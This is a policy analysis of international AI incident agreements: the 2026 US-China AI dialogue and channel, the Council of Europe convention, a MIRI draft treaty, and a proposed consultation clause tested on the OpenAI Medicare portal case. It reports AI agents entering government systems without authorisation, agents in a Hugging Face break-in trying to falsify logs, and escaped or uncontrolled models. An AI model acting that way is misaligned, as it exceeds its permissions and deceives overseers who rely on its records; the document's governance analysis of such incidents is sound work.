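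No official dialogue followed for about two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this remarkable given the growing number of incidents. American officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that in the spring of 2026, alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, revived the idea of an emergency channel. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

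### Two versions of the September agreement

President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its summary of the results late on the 25th, and China published its own the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

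| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two sides agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

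The difference over dates is small. A session in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

The two governments' different names for AI could matter more. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the ministry kept using "AI". The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, so for now the two names seem to cover the same thing. But if a fairly ordinary program caused an accident, a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that the program was not superintelligent.

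More importantly, neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or specifies what a government must do when it receives a warning. Neither limits what either country may build or do with AI. The parties could break the agreement only by failing to set up the dialogue and the channel or by missing the November exchange.

China's text also says that the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI system seemed to have started an attack, officers might well use the crisis line first. The text does not explain how that line would relate to the AI channel.

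### Who runs the dialogue

On 28 September, China's commerce ministry said the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, would set up the dialogue within the trade talks they already lead, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said they had held a first session during the trade consultations of 20 to 23 September and would hold the next before the end of November. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had described the September exchanges as candid and constructive.

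This makes it unclear which meeting counts as the first. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that, according to the American administration, the inaugural talks would take place in November. But the White House's phrase, "the next exchange", fits the Chinese account better.

Placing AI under the trade talks helps because the people involved already meet regularly and can reach their presidents, but it ties the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The leaders still met two days later, so the link did no visible harm that time. A later dispute could still interrupt the dialogue, since the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and New START's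 commission stopped meeting because of a dispute about something else.

### Bessent's speech and the meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent described the plan on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private association in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. The two governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

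According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent had in mind one government notifying the other about an incident involving its own models. That is a duty to warn at most, since he did not mention the other side asking questions. EconoTimes also notes that China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority among the subjects for discussion, so these may have been American hopes more than an agreed agenda.

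Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Beijing's account called for more coordination on AI safety risks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

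Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

These are two different rules. A drone that selects and destroys a single truck without human approval would break the first, which covers any military decision, but probably not the second. A government accused of breaking the understanding could choose whichever rule suited it.

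It would also be hard to show what Xi had accepted. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and Xi's published words do not mention military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is the closest the two countries have come to a general limit on military AI, and so to something one could accuse the other of breaching. But it has no agreed text, and nobody has said how a government should raise a suspected violation.

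Trump's own position is unclear. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He also told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

The statements are compatible if he objects to an international regulator but not to arrangements between the two countries that leave American companies alone. On that reading, he might accept a duty to consult, since it does not control what anyone builds. But he could also see a duty to explain an American company's conduct to Beijing as the kind of control he rejects.

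### Whether the arrangements are working

It is not publicly known whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. The leaders discussed AI on the 19th, and *The Korea Times* had suggested in September that the promised exchange might be that meeting. Bessent also said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The leaders' conversation fulfilled the promise unless the governments meant a working session of specialists, which neither has shown took place.

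There is also no public information on whether the channel is operating. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of it as something the two countries were establishing. *The Straits Times*' report from Shenzhen is more cautious than the September texts. It says the two sides have agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, and that its scope and operation are unclear.

Neither government has published what would trigger a warning. The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give. EconoTimes noted the same gap on 17 November and added that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert.

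Some of this may exist in confidential papers. The SALT commission had detailed rules and met in private, so secrecy does not prove that officials have agreed on nothing. But other governments and the companies that would have to supply the information cannot rely on a threshold they have never seen.

### What specialists think the channel needs

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the main AI companies to report serious incidents. This seems right, because a government cannot warn the other about an incident it does not know about. In the Hugging Face case, the company that ran the agents and the company they attacked were both private, and either could have known about the attack before any official did.

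The governments would then need to agree on a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

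An agent that enters a foreign database without damaging anything would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's, as would an incident like the OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government health portal. A low threshold would catch near misses and give officials practice in using the channel, but it could also overwhelm them with minor reports, and companies would resist it. With a high threshold, the two sides would communicate only in a crisis, when they trust each other least.

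Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She told VOA that news of anything affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. A duty to warn is not enough on its own for deliberate attacks, because a government might warn its rival about an attack by criminals or terrorists but will not announce one it is carrying out itself. In that case the victim would have to ask about the attack, and the other government would have to be obliged to reply.

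The channel also needs people who understand the reports. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. This will be difficult, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, because in both countries the people who know most about testing AI models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The paper lists about ten agencies and offices with something to contribute on the American side alone. A Treasury official could receive a warning within minutes but be unable to judge whether it is credible.

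Triolo expects a channel to remain useful during tension, but thinks its survival depends on how it protects sensitive information. Explaining how an agent escaped may reveal what the model can do, and explaining how the victim noticed may reveal the victim's defences. Chan suggests starting with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. That would be enough for a simple warning, but perhaps not to rebut an accusation, which may require the accused to show logs or test results.

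Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a similar order for the dialogue as a whole, starting with narrowly defined technical risks and moving to red lines only after some trust has returned. The argument is that a modest exchange is possible now, whereas Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, likewise told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

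If the two governments wait until they trust each other, an event whose status is unclear may happen first. An obligation to answer questions about such an event would require them to agree only that a serious intrusion from one country's territory entitles the other to an explanation. They would not need to agree on any red lines.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a binding convention on AI that contains a duty to consult. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among those that signed that day. China did not take part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation, after the convention enters into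 force.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A signature alone does not bind a state to the duties described below. The organisation's treaty office publishes the current list of ratifications, which shows whether the convention is in force and for whom.

Parties to the convention promise to ensure that public authorities, and private companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. For other private companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules directly or address the risks in another suitable way. A breach will therefore usually concern what a government did or failed to do at home, and need not involve an accident.

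Three articles deal with compliance:

- Article 23 sets up a Conference of the Parties, in which the parties "shall consult periodically". They discuss problems in applying the convention, can make recommendations on what it means, and help to settle disputes amicably. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers asks.
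- Article 24 requires each party to report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies.
- Article 29 covers disputes over interpretation or application. The parties concerned "shall seek a settlement" through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including the conference.

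Suppose party A believes party B's police are using a face recognition system that violates the convention. Under Article 29, A can raise a dispute on its own, without the support of four allies or a great power, and B must try to settle it. This is more than the United States and China owe each other under their September texts. But B has no deadline and no list of things it must provide. The convention gives no one the power to investigate, and the conference cannot impose a penalty. If B refuses to take the matter to the conference, A needs the Secretary General, the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties to convene it.

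The duty to report is a clearer obligation, and a party that misses its two-year deadline breaches it even if no incident has occurred. But an incident does not trigger a report, so a party whose AI system caused a serious accident the day after it reported could wait until its next periodic report to discuss it. Article 25 requires parties to exchange relevant and useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but only "as appropriate", which gives them considerable discretion over what to share and when.

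The largest gap is in Article 3, which defines the convention's scope. Matters of national defence fall outside it altogether. A party also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Systems still in research and development are exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

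Under that last exception, the convention might cover an AI agent that escaped from a company's test and shut down a foreign hospital. It probably would not cover an intelligence agency's agent that did the same thing. The convention does not specify who decides whether an activity protects national security, which is roughly the problem the Pact of Paris had with self-defence. If a government made that claim, another party could treat it as a dispute over how the convention applies and ask for negotiations, but the government could answer that its reasons are secret.

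## What a consultation clause in an AI agreement would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft so far of an international agreement on AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, published it in November 2025. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and move most AI chips into monitored data centres. Article XI sets out what happens when one member suspects another of breaking the rules.

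### Article XI of the draft

The procedure has four steps:

1. Any party can raise a concern about possible non-compliance or an ambiguous situation. It notifies the other party and tells the Executive Council and the head of the coalition's technical staff.
2. The other party must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
3. If this does not resolve the matter, the first party can ask the Council to help judge it, and can request a challenge inspection. The Council shares what it knows, and may have the technical staff gather documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.
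4. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

The first two steps amount to a duty to consult. They do not specify what the clarification must contain, and they do not require the two sides to meet.

Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but cut its deadline from ten days to five because digital developments can spread quickly. They add that even five days may be too long, and their figures support this. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week for a run of 10²² operations. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a banned run of 10²⁴ would take 2,240 chips five days and 10,000 chips about 27 hours. A state that had hidden 10,000 chips could finish the run before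 it had to acknowledge the question. A shorter deadline would not solve this unless something also stopped the run in the meantime.

The later steps go beyond consultation, because the Council can judge the dispute and act on its judgement. None of the penalties is automatic, but they go much further than those in the weapons conventions. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

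Article XII also lets a party take Protective Actions without a finding if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The draft describes this as a last resort and says other measures should come first, except in emergencies. Still, a data centre could be attacked on the third day, while its government is preparing an answer due on the fifth. Scher and colleagues hope their timetable is fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

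### The nuclear accident convention

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It entered into force a month later (International Atomic Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). It covers accidents whether or not anyone broke a rule.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may spread radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect their safety. This includes accidents at private facilities under its jurisdiction. The state must then promptly send the information it has, including the time and place, the "assumed or established cause", monitoring results and planned protective measures, and add to it as the emergency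 develops. A government can therefore report an accident before it knows what went wrong.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident contains two duties to consult. Under Article 6, a state that has supplied information must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more information or for consultations on limiting the harm. Under Article 11, parties that disagree about what the convention means or how it applies must consult. If they haven't settled the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. States can opt out of arbitration and the Court, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the convention's page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

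An AI agreement should avoid a gap in Article 6, which binds a state that is providing information and so does not clearly apply to a government that conceals an accident. A neighbouring state would have to treat the silence as a dispute under Article 11, which sets no deadline for a first reply.

The nuclear precedent also has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is hard to detect, that private organisations do much of the work on it, and that people disagree about its risks. The difficulty of detection matters most here, because other countries can measure fallout, whereas an AI agent may leave evidence only in logs that its developer or its victim controls. An AI clause therefore has to cover records, and the companies that hold them, in more detail than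 the nuclear convention does.

### The trigger

A broad consultation clause would let a government ask about a serious incident or a suspected breach without having to decide which it is facing. If the clause covered only suspected breaches, a government whose hospitals had failed after an intrusion by a foreign AI agent would first have to identify a promise that someone broke. Under a clause limited to incidents, nobody could ask about a secret training run that had not yet harmed anyone. Article XI comes close to covering both, but it is narrower because a concern must relate to the implementation of the agreement.

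Other incident procedures do not replace consultation. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI companies, warns against confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, and a report as going to a designated government body. In a consultation, by contrast, a foreign government asks the questions and is entitled to an answer.

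Drafters also have to decide how serious an incident must be to trigger consultation. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that documented AI risk incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a different database that recorded 370 in 2025. The gap presumably reflects what each database counts, and it suggests that the workload of a consultation channel would depend heavily on how the agreement defines an incident.

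A threshold based on harm can miss events that governments need to discuss early. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise California's law on advanced AI for this. Under that law, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only once it leads to death, injury or property damage. But a developer may detect the theft and never learn what the thief did afterwards.

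Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately, even without confirmed harm: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its system. They would also group small incidents that share a cause and assess them together. When they applied their criteria to ten incidents, five led to international escalation, two to an alert, and three to no international response. One of those three involved military targeting, which they set aside because existing rules exclude it. The exercise tests the wording of the criteria more than how officials would apply them under pressure.

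A consultation clause should cover military systems, because excluding them would let a government refuse questions about the matters most likely to escalate. The clause can protect military secrets by limiting what a government has to show.

### Who can call a consultation

A single party should be able to call a consultation. The British draft of 1933 required a request from five parties, including a great power. Under that rule, a small state would need its allies' support to call one, even during an incident that might last only hours.

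A government could use the right to request consultations to harass a rival. To limit this, the clause can cap the number of questions in each request and require the government to describe the event, say when it happened and explain why it is suspicious. Under those limits, Russia could not have made a filing as large as its 2022 one, but it could still have asked its main questions.

A breach can involve several countries. Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. A country seeking consultation should be able to send its request to all three governments, and each should answer for what happened under its jurisdiction. Otherwise, each could plausibly refer the questions to the other two.

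Each party also needs a contact point staffed day and night, as the nuclear convention requires. A meeting should take place within a few days of either side's request, by secure video if necessary, so that nobody can blame a missed meeting on visas or flights.

### Three deadlines

Existing rules and proposals mostly set deadlines for companies, and they vary with the purpose of the report.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require a developer to notify its government within 24 hours of discovering an incident and to provide continuous updates afterward. An article in Just Security, an American online journal, proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets shorter deadlines for more serious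 events, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

| Rule or proposal | Who informs whom | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *AI threats to national security* | Developer to its government | 24 hours |
| Just Security | Safety institutes to each other | 24 to 48 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
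| Article XI | Accused state to the state that asked | 36 hours to acknowledge; five days to clarify |

Fixed periods are better than words such as "promptly". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed period. A regulator can perhaps settle what that means for a company, but two governments would each have their own view of what delay was undue.

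A clause needs three deadlines because the accused government can provide some responses faster than others. It can confirm receipt almost at once, so six hours is enough if someone is always on duty. Forty-eight hours seems reasonable for the first facts, which would cover whether the system is still running, who operates it and what the government has done to contain it. That gives the developer 24 hours to inform its government and the government 24 hours to check the information and pass it on.

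The clause could allow ten days for a full explanation, twice what Article XI allows, because engineers may have to reconstruct what an agent did across many machines. A government that has to explain too soon may deny everything. The extra time is less dangerous if the government has already supplied the first facts and stopped any continuing harm. The clause should also let the government correct an early mistake without the correction counting as proof of bad faith.

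### Who attends

The accused government may know less about the event than the company that ran the system. If only diplomats attend, they will have to check at home before answering most of the questions. If the company attends as a separate participant, the government can blame it for an unsatisfactory answer.

A reasonable compromise is for the developer to attend as part of its government's delegation. The developer's engineers would answer technical questions, while the government would remain responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the answers. Each delegation also needs an official with authority to order a system shut down. If the victim is a company, it should attend too, since it may have the only independent record of the intrusion.

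This works only if domestic law obliges companies to cooperate. The United States passed a law in 1998 and issued regulations to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement could require each party to pass a similar law before the agreement binds it.

### Records

Companies can overwrite logs and update models within hours, often for ordinary reasons, so the duty to preserve records has to begin when the request arrives. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, would devote the first six hours to preserving evidence before anyone interprets it.

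For an incident with an AI agent, the important records are:

- the exact version of the model, including its weights;
- the instructions and permissions the agent had;
- logs of what it did and which outside systems it reached;
- any alerts, and who saw them.

For a suspected training run, they are the code, the record of which chips ran it and the total number of operations.

In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents tried to falsify logs, so the duty should also cover copies of logs that an agent could not have reached, such as those held by a separate cloud or network provider.

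A party can preserve weights and logs without handing them over, since both may be too sensitive to share. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues includes a way to inspect such records on site, although they wrote it for routine checks on training runs. Inspectors examine code and data at the facility under supervision, the system records what they look at, and they cannot take storage devices away.

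A government could also send the other side a digital fingerprint of each file along with the first facts. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it no longer matches if anyone later alters the file. It reveals almost nothing about the contents of a large file, but it cannot prove that the file was complete or accurate when the government computed the code.

The accused government's written account should follow a fixed list, as in the nuclear convention. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a report under the EU's Code covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and a root cause analysis. The company must keep the documents for five years. Apart from the root cause, a government could fill in much of this list within 48 hours and complete it by the tenth day.

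### Interim measures without admission of fault

An interim measure limits harm while the parties establish the facts. It might involve cutting an agent off from the internet, closing the accounts it uses or pausing a training run.

Governments will be slow to take interim measures if these look like an admission of a breach, so the clause should state that nobody may use them as evidence of one. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules similarly require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, which gives people less reason to hide them.

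The draft agreement has several measures of this kind outside Article XI, none of which depends on a finding by the Council. Its technical staff can order a pause in a training run if they see worrying capabilities or behaviour. If they cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off. A party that discovers an oversized run must report it and, if it is still going, halt it.

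A rival could abuse interim measures by making accusations to slow down a competitor. Finke puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at about seven months, so a two-week pause in all training would shrink that lead by roughly a fifteenth, a substantial but bearable loss if the alarm was false. The pause should end after 14 days unless someone other than the accuser decides that the danger continues.

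### Who makes a finding

Article XI gives this task to the Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all the Council's proactive decisions, and the draft does not exclude a member from voting on its own case. Either country could apparently block a finding against itself. It could also block a challenge inspection of its own sites, which requires consensus too.

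The two countries could still find any other party in violation. Scher and colleagues defend this structure on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI. Each of the two countries would also run its own verification programme and receive everything the technical staff collect. Each government could then form a private opinion about the other, but these programmes would not produce a finding that third countries could rely on.

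Excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote works when enough parties remain. In an agreement with 20 parties, a two-thirds majority of the other 18 is 12, so the accuser needs wide support and no single government can block a finding. In an agreement between two states, the rule would leave nobody to vote.

For two states, it makes more sense to have experts establish the facts and let each government decide for itself whether the other broke the agreement. Each state could name one expert, and the chair would come from a list that both approved when they signed. If the states could not agree on a chair, they would draw lots, so that neither could stop the process by refusing every name. The experts would report only what happened, for example that an agent running on servers in one country shut down a hospital in the other.

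Some rules can make it easier to reach a verdict once the facts are clear. Under Article II of the draft, for example, the parties must assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, so an accused party can dispute the size of a training run but gains little by explaining its motives.

### What the parties may do afterwards

Drafters who want consultation without automatic sanctions can let each party choose its response within limits. The agreement could allow a party to publish the experts' report, withhold information or benefits it owes the violator under the agreement, or take other proportionate countermeasures. Article XII of the draft authorises armed force, but the agreement should not, because the prospect of attack gives an accused party a strong reason to hide the location of its data centres and chips.

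Finke assumes that great powers would comply with such an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. If so, publication may be the most effective response available, so the clause should not let the accused veto it. The experts can remove technical secrets from the public version.

The clause can also reward cooperation. General international law does not seem to make a wronged state wait for consultations to end before it takes countermeasures, but the parties could agree to wait for as long as the accused state meets its deadlines and takes interim measures. A state that answered late would lose this protection without facing an automatic penalty, and it would know exactly when the others became free to act.

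### Suspension and withdrawal

A party dissatisfied with the answers it receives in consultation may want to suspend its own obligations or withdraw. The agreement has to allow enough time for consultation without binding a state to terms that others have abandoned.

Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time the state would have to move its large chip clusters abroad or disable them, and afterwards it could still face Protective Actions. They want to prevent a race in which one departure leads to others. But a government that wanted to develop advanced AI might prefer to cheat secretly if leaving openly meant giving up its hardware first.

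Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal. This is meant for a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up with the members, who need time to respond. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period the members might still be waiting to withdraw when the outsider was ready to train. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had a notice period of four months or less. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no such outsider existed, partly because states have disputed withdrawals from other treaties.

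Without a withdrawal clause, states could still leave under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress might qualify. An express clause with a notice period at least gives the other parties a date to plan for.

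Withdrawal for this reason has little to do with a breach, so questioning an accused party would not help. The members could still use the notice period to consult about the outsider, and perhaps agree to raise their training limit. A state can also change its mind during the notice period, as North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, although it announced its withdrawal again in 2003.

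Consultation should normally come before a party acts on a suspected breach. The accused party would have ten days to explain itself fully and the experts would have 30, for a total of 40 days, which is well within four months. A party should be able to suspend its obligations sooner if the accused misses a deadline or refuses to contain continuing harm.

An accused state might also withdraw to avoid answering. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a precedent for preventing this. A state that is in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires stays bound until it is no longer in one. An AI agreement could keep a departing state bound to finish any open consultation and preserve the records. The state could still refuse to cooperate, but it could not claim that its duty had ended.

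Under Finke's main proposal, the agreement would last five years while a new organisation works out when the limits could safely be relaxed. One possible condition is an absence of AI incidents, though Finke recognises that someone could cause incidents deliberately to keep the limits in place. The opposite problem seems just as likely, because governments that wanted the limits relaxed would have a reason not to report incidents or ask about them. The organisation would do better to examine how well the parties handled the incidents they disclosed.

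### A model clause

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), writing for Chatham House, consider international coordination on AI close to impossible under present conditions. Chatham House has also argued for ready-made tools that governments can use in a crisis without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty. A consultation clause could be one such tool. If two governments adopted it before agreeing on any limits, it would at first cover only incidents and breaches of the clause itself.

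The following text is an illustration, in plain words, for an agreement between two or more states. Its time limits are suggestions.

1. *Trigger.* A party may request a consultation if it suspects that another party has broken this agreement or is about to. It may also do so after an AI incident that may involve another party's territory, companies or armed forces. Incidents include the theft of a powerful model's weights and a developer's loss of control over such a model, even if no harm has followed yet. The request need not say whether the event was a breach.
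2. *Request.* One party is enough. It describes the event, gives its reasons and asks no more than ten questions.
3. *Deadlines.* The party that receives the request acknowledges it within six hours, gives the first facts within 48 hours and provides a full explanation within ten days. If either side asks for a meeting, they hold it within 72 hours, by secure video if necessary.
4. *Attendance.* Each government sends an official who can order a system shut down. The party answering the request brings the developer or operator, and is responsible for what they say.
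5. *Records.* On receiving the request, that party ensures that everyone under its jurisdiction preserves the relevant models, logs and instructions for five years. It lets the experts in paragraph 7 examine them under supervision, without taking copies.
6. *Interim measures.* Within 24 hours, it takes reasonable steps to stop any continuing harm and pauses any training run in question. These measures last up to 14 days, or longer if the chair of the experts finds that the danger continues. Nobody may treat them as an admission of fault.
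7. *Facts and findings.* If the matter is still open after ten days, either side may refer it to three experts. Each side names one, and they choose the chair from an agreed list, by lot if necessary. If a side names nobody within three days, the chair does so. The experts report on the facts within 30 days of the referral. If at least five parties are not involved in the dispute, two thirds of them may then find that a breach occurred and who is responsible.
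8. *Response.* No penalty follows automatically. The other parties take no countermeasures before the experts report, as long as the party answering the request meets its deadlines and takes the interim measures. After that, each may publish the report without its technical secrets and take any lawful and proportionate measure. This agreement does not authorise armed force.
9. *Suspension and withdrawal.* A party may suspend its obligations because of a suspected breach only after the experts report, or once the other party misses a deadline or refuses interim measures. It may withdraw on four months' notice, but must complete any open consultation and keep the records.

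## The clause tested on three AI cases

The model clause takes effect when a government makes a request, so it helps only a government that knows it has something to ask about. In the summer of 2026, Australia did not know it had anything to ask about.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was testing an experimental model and had asked it about government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public material, including internal files, source code, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, which Australian officials said were in separate systems.

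The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fuller chronology, based on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The last column of the table below assumes that Australia and the United States had both accepted the model clause, and that Australia sent a request as soon as its prime minister's office knew.

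| Date in Australia | What happened | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Nothing |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Nothing |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nothing |
| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail, almost 36 hours later | Nothing |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | Nothing |
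| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | An American acknowledgement within six hours of the request |
| 21 September | | The first facts |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and publishes its account | A full explanation |

The clause would have gained Australia very little time. The full explanation would have been due on the day OpenAI's apology appeared, and the clause would not have shortened the 83 days between the breach and the e-mail.

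The United States could also have disputed whether the clause applied. The clause covers an AI incident only if it causes or nearly causes serious harm, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The clause also covers a developer's loss of control over a powerful model, but OpenAI might have said it could have switched the model off at any time. Adding unauthorised entry into a government's systems to the list of triggers would be simpler.

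The larger problem is that the clause directs questions to a government when a private company held the information. The US government may have known no more than the Australian government did. OpenAI's agents had also got into American government sites, including one of the Securities and Exchange Commission's. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that Albanese did not know about these other cases when he announced the Medicare breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches.

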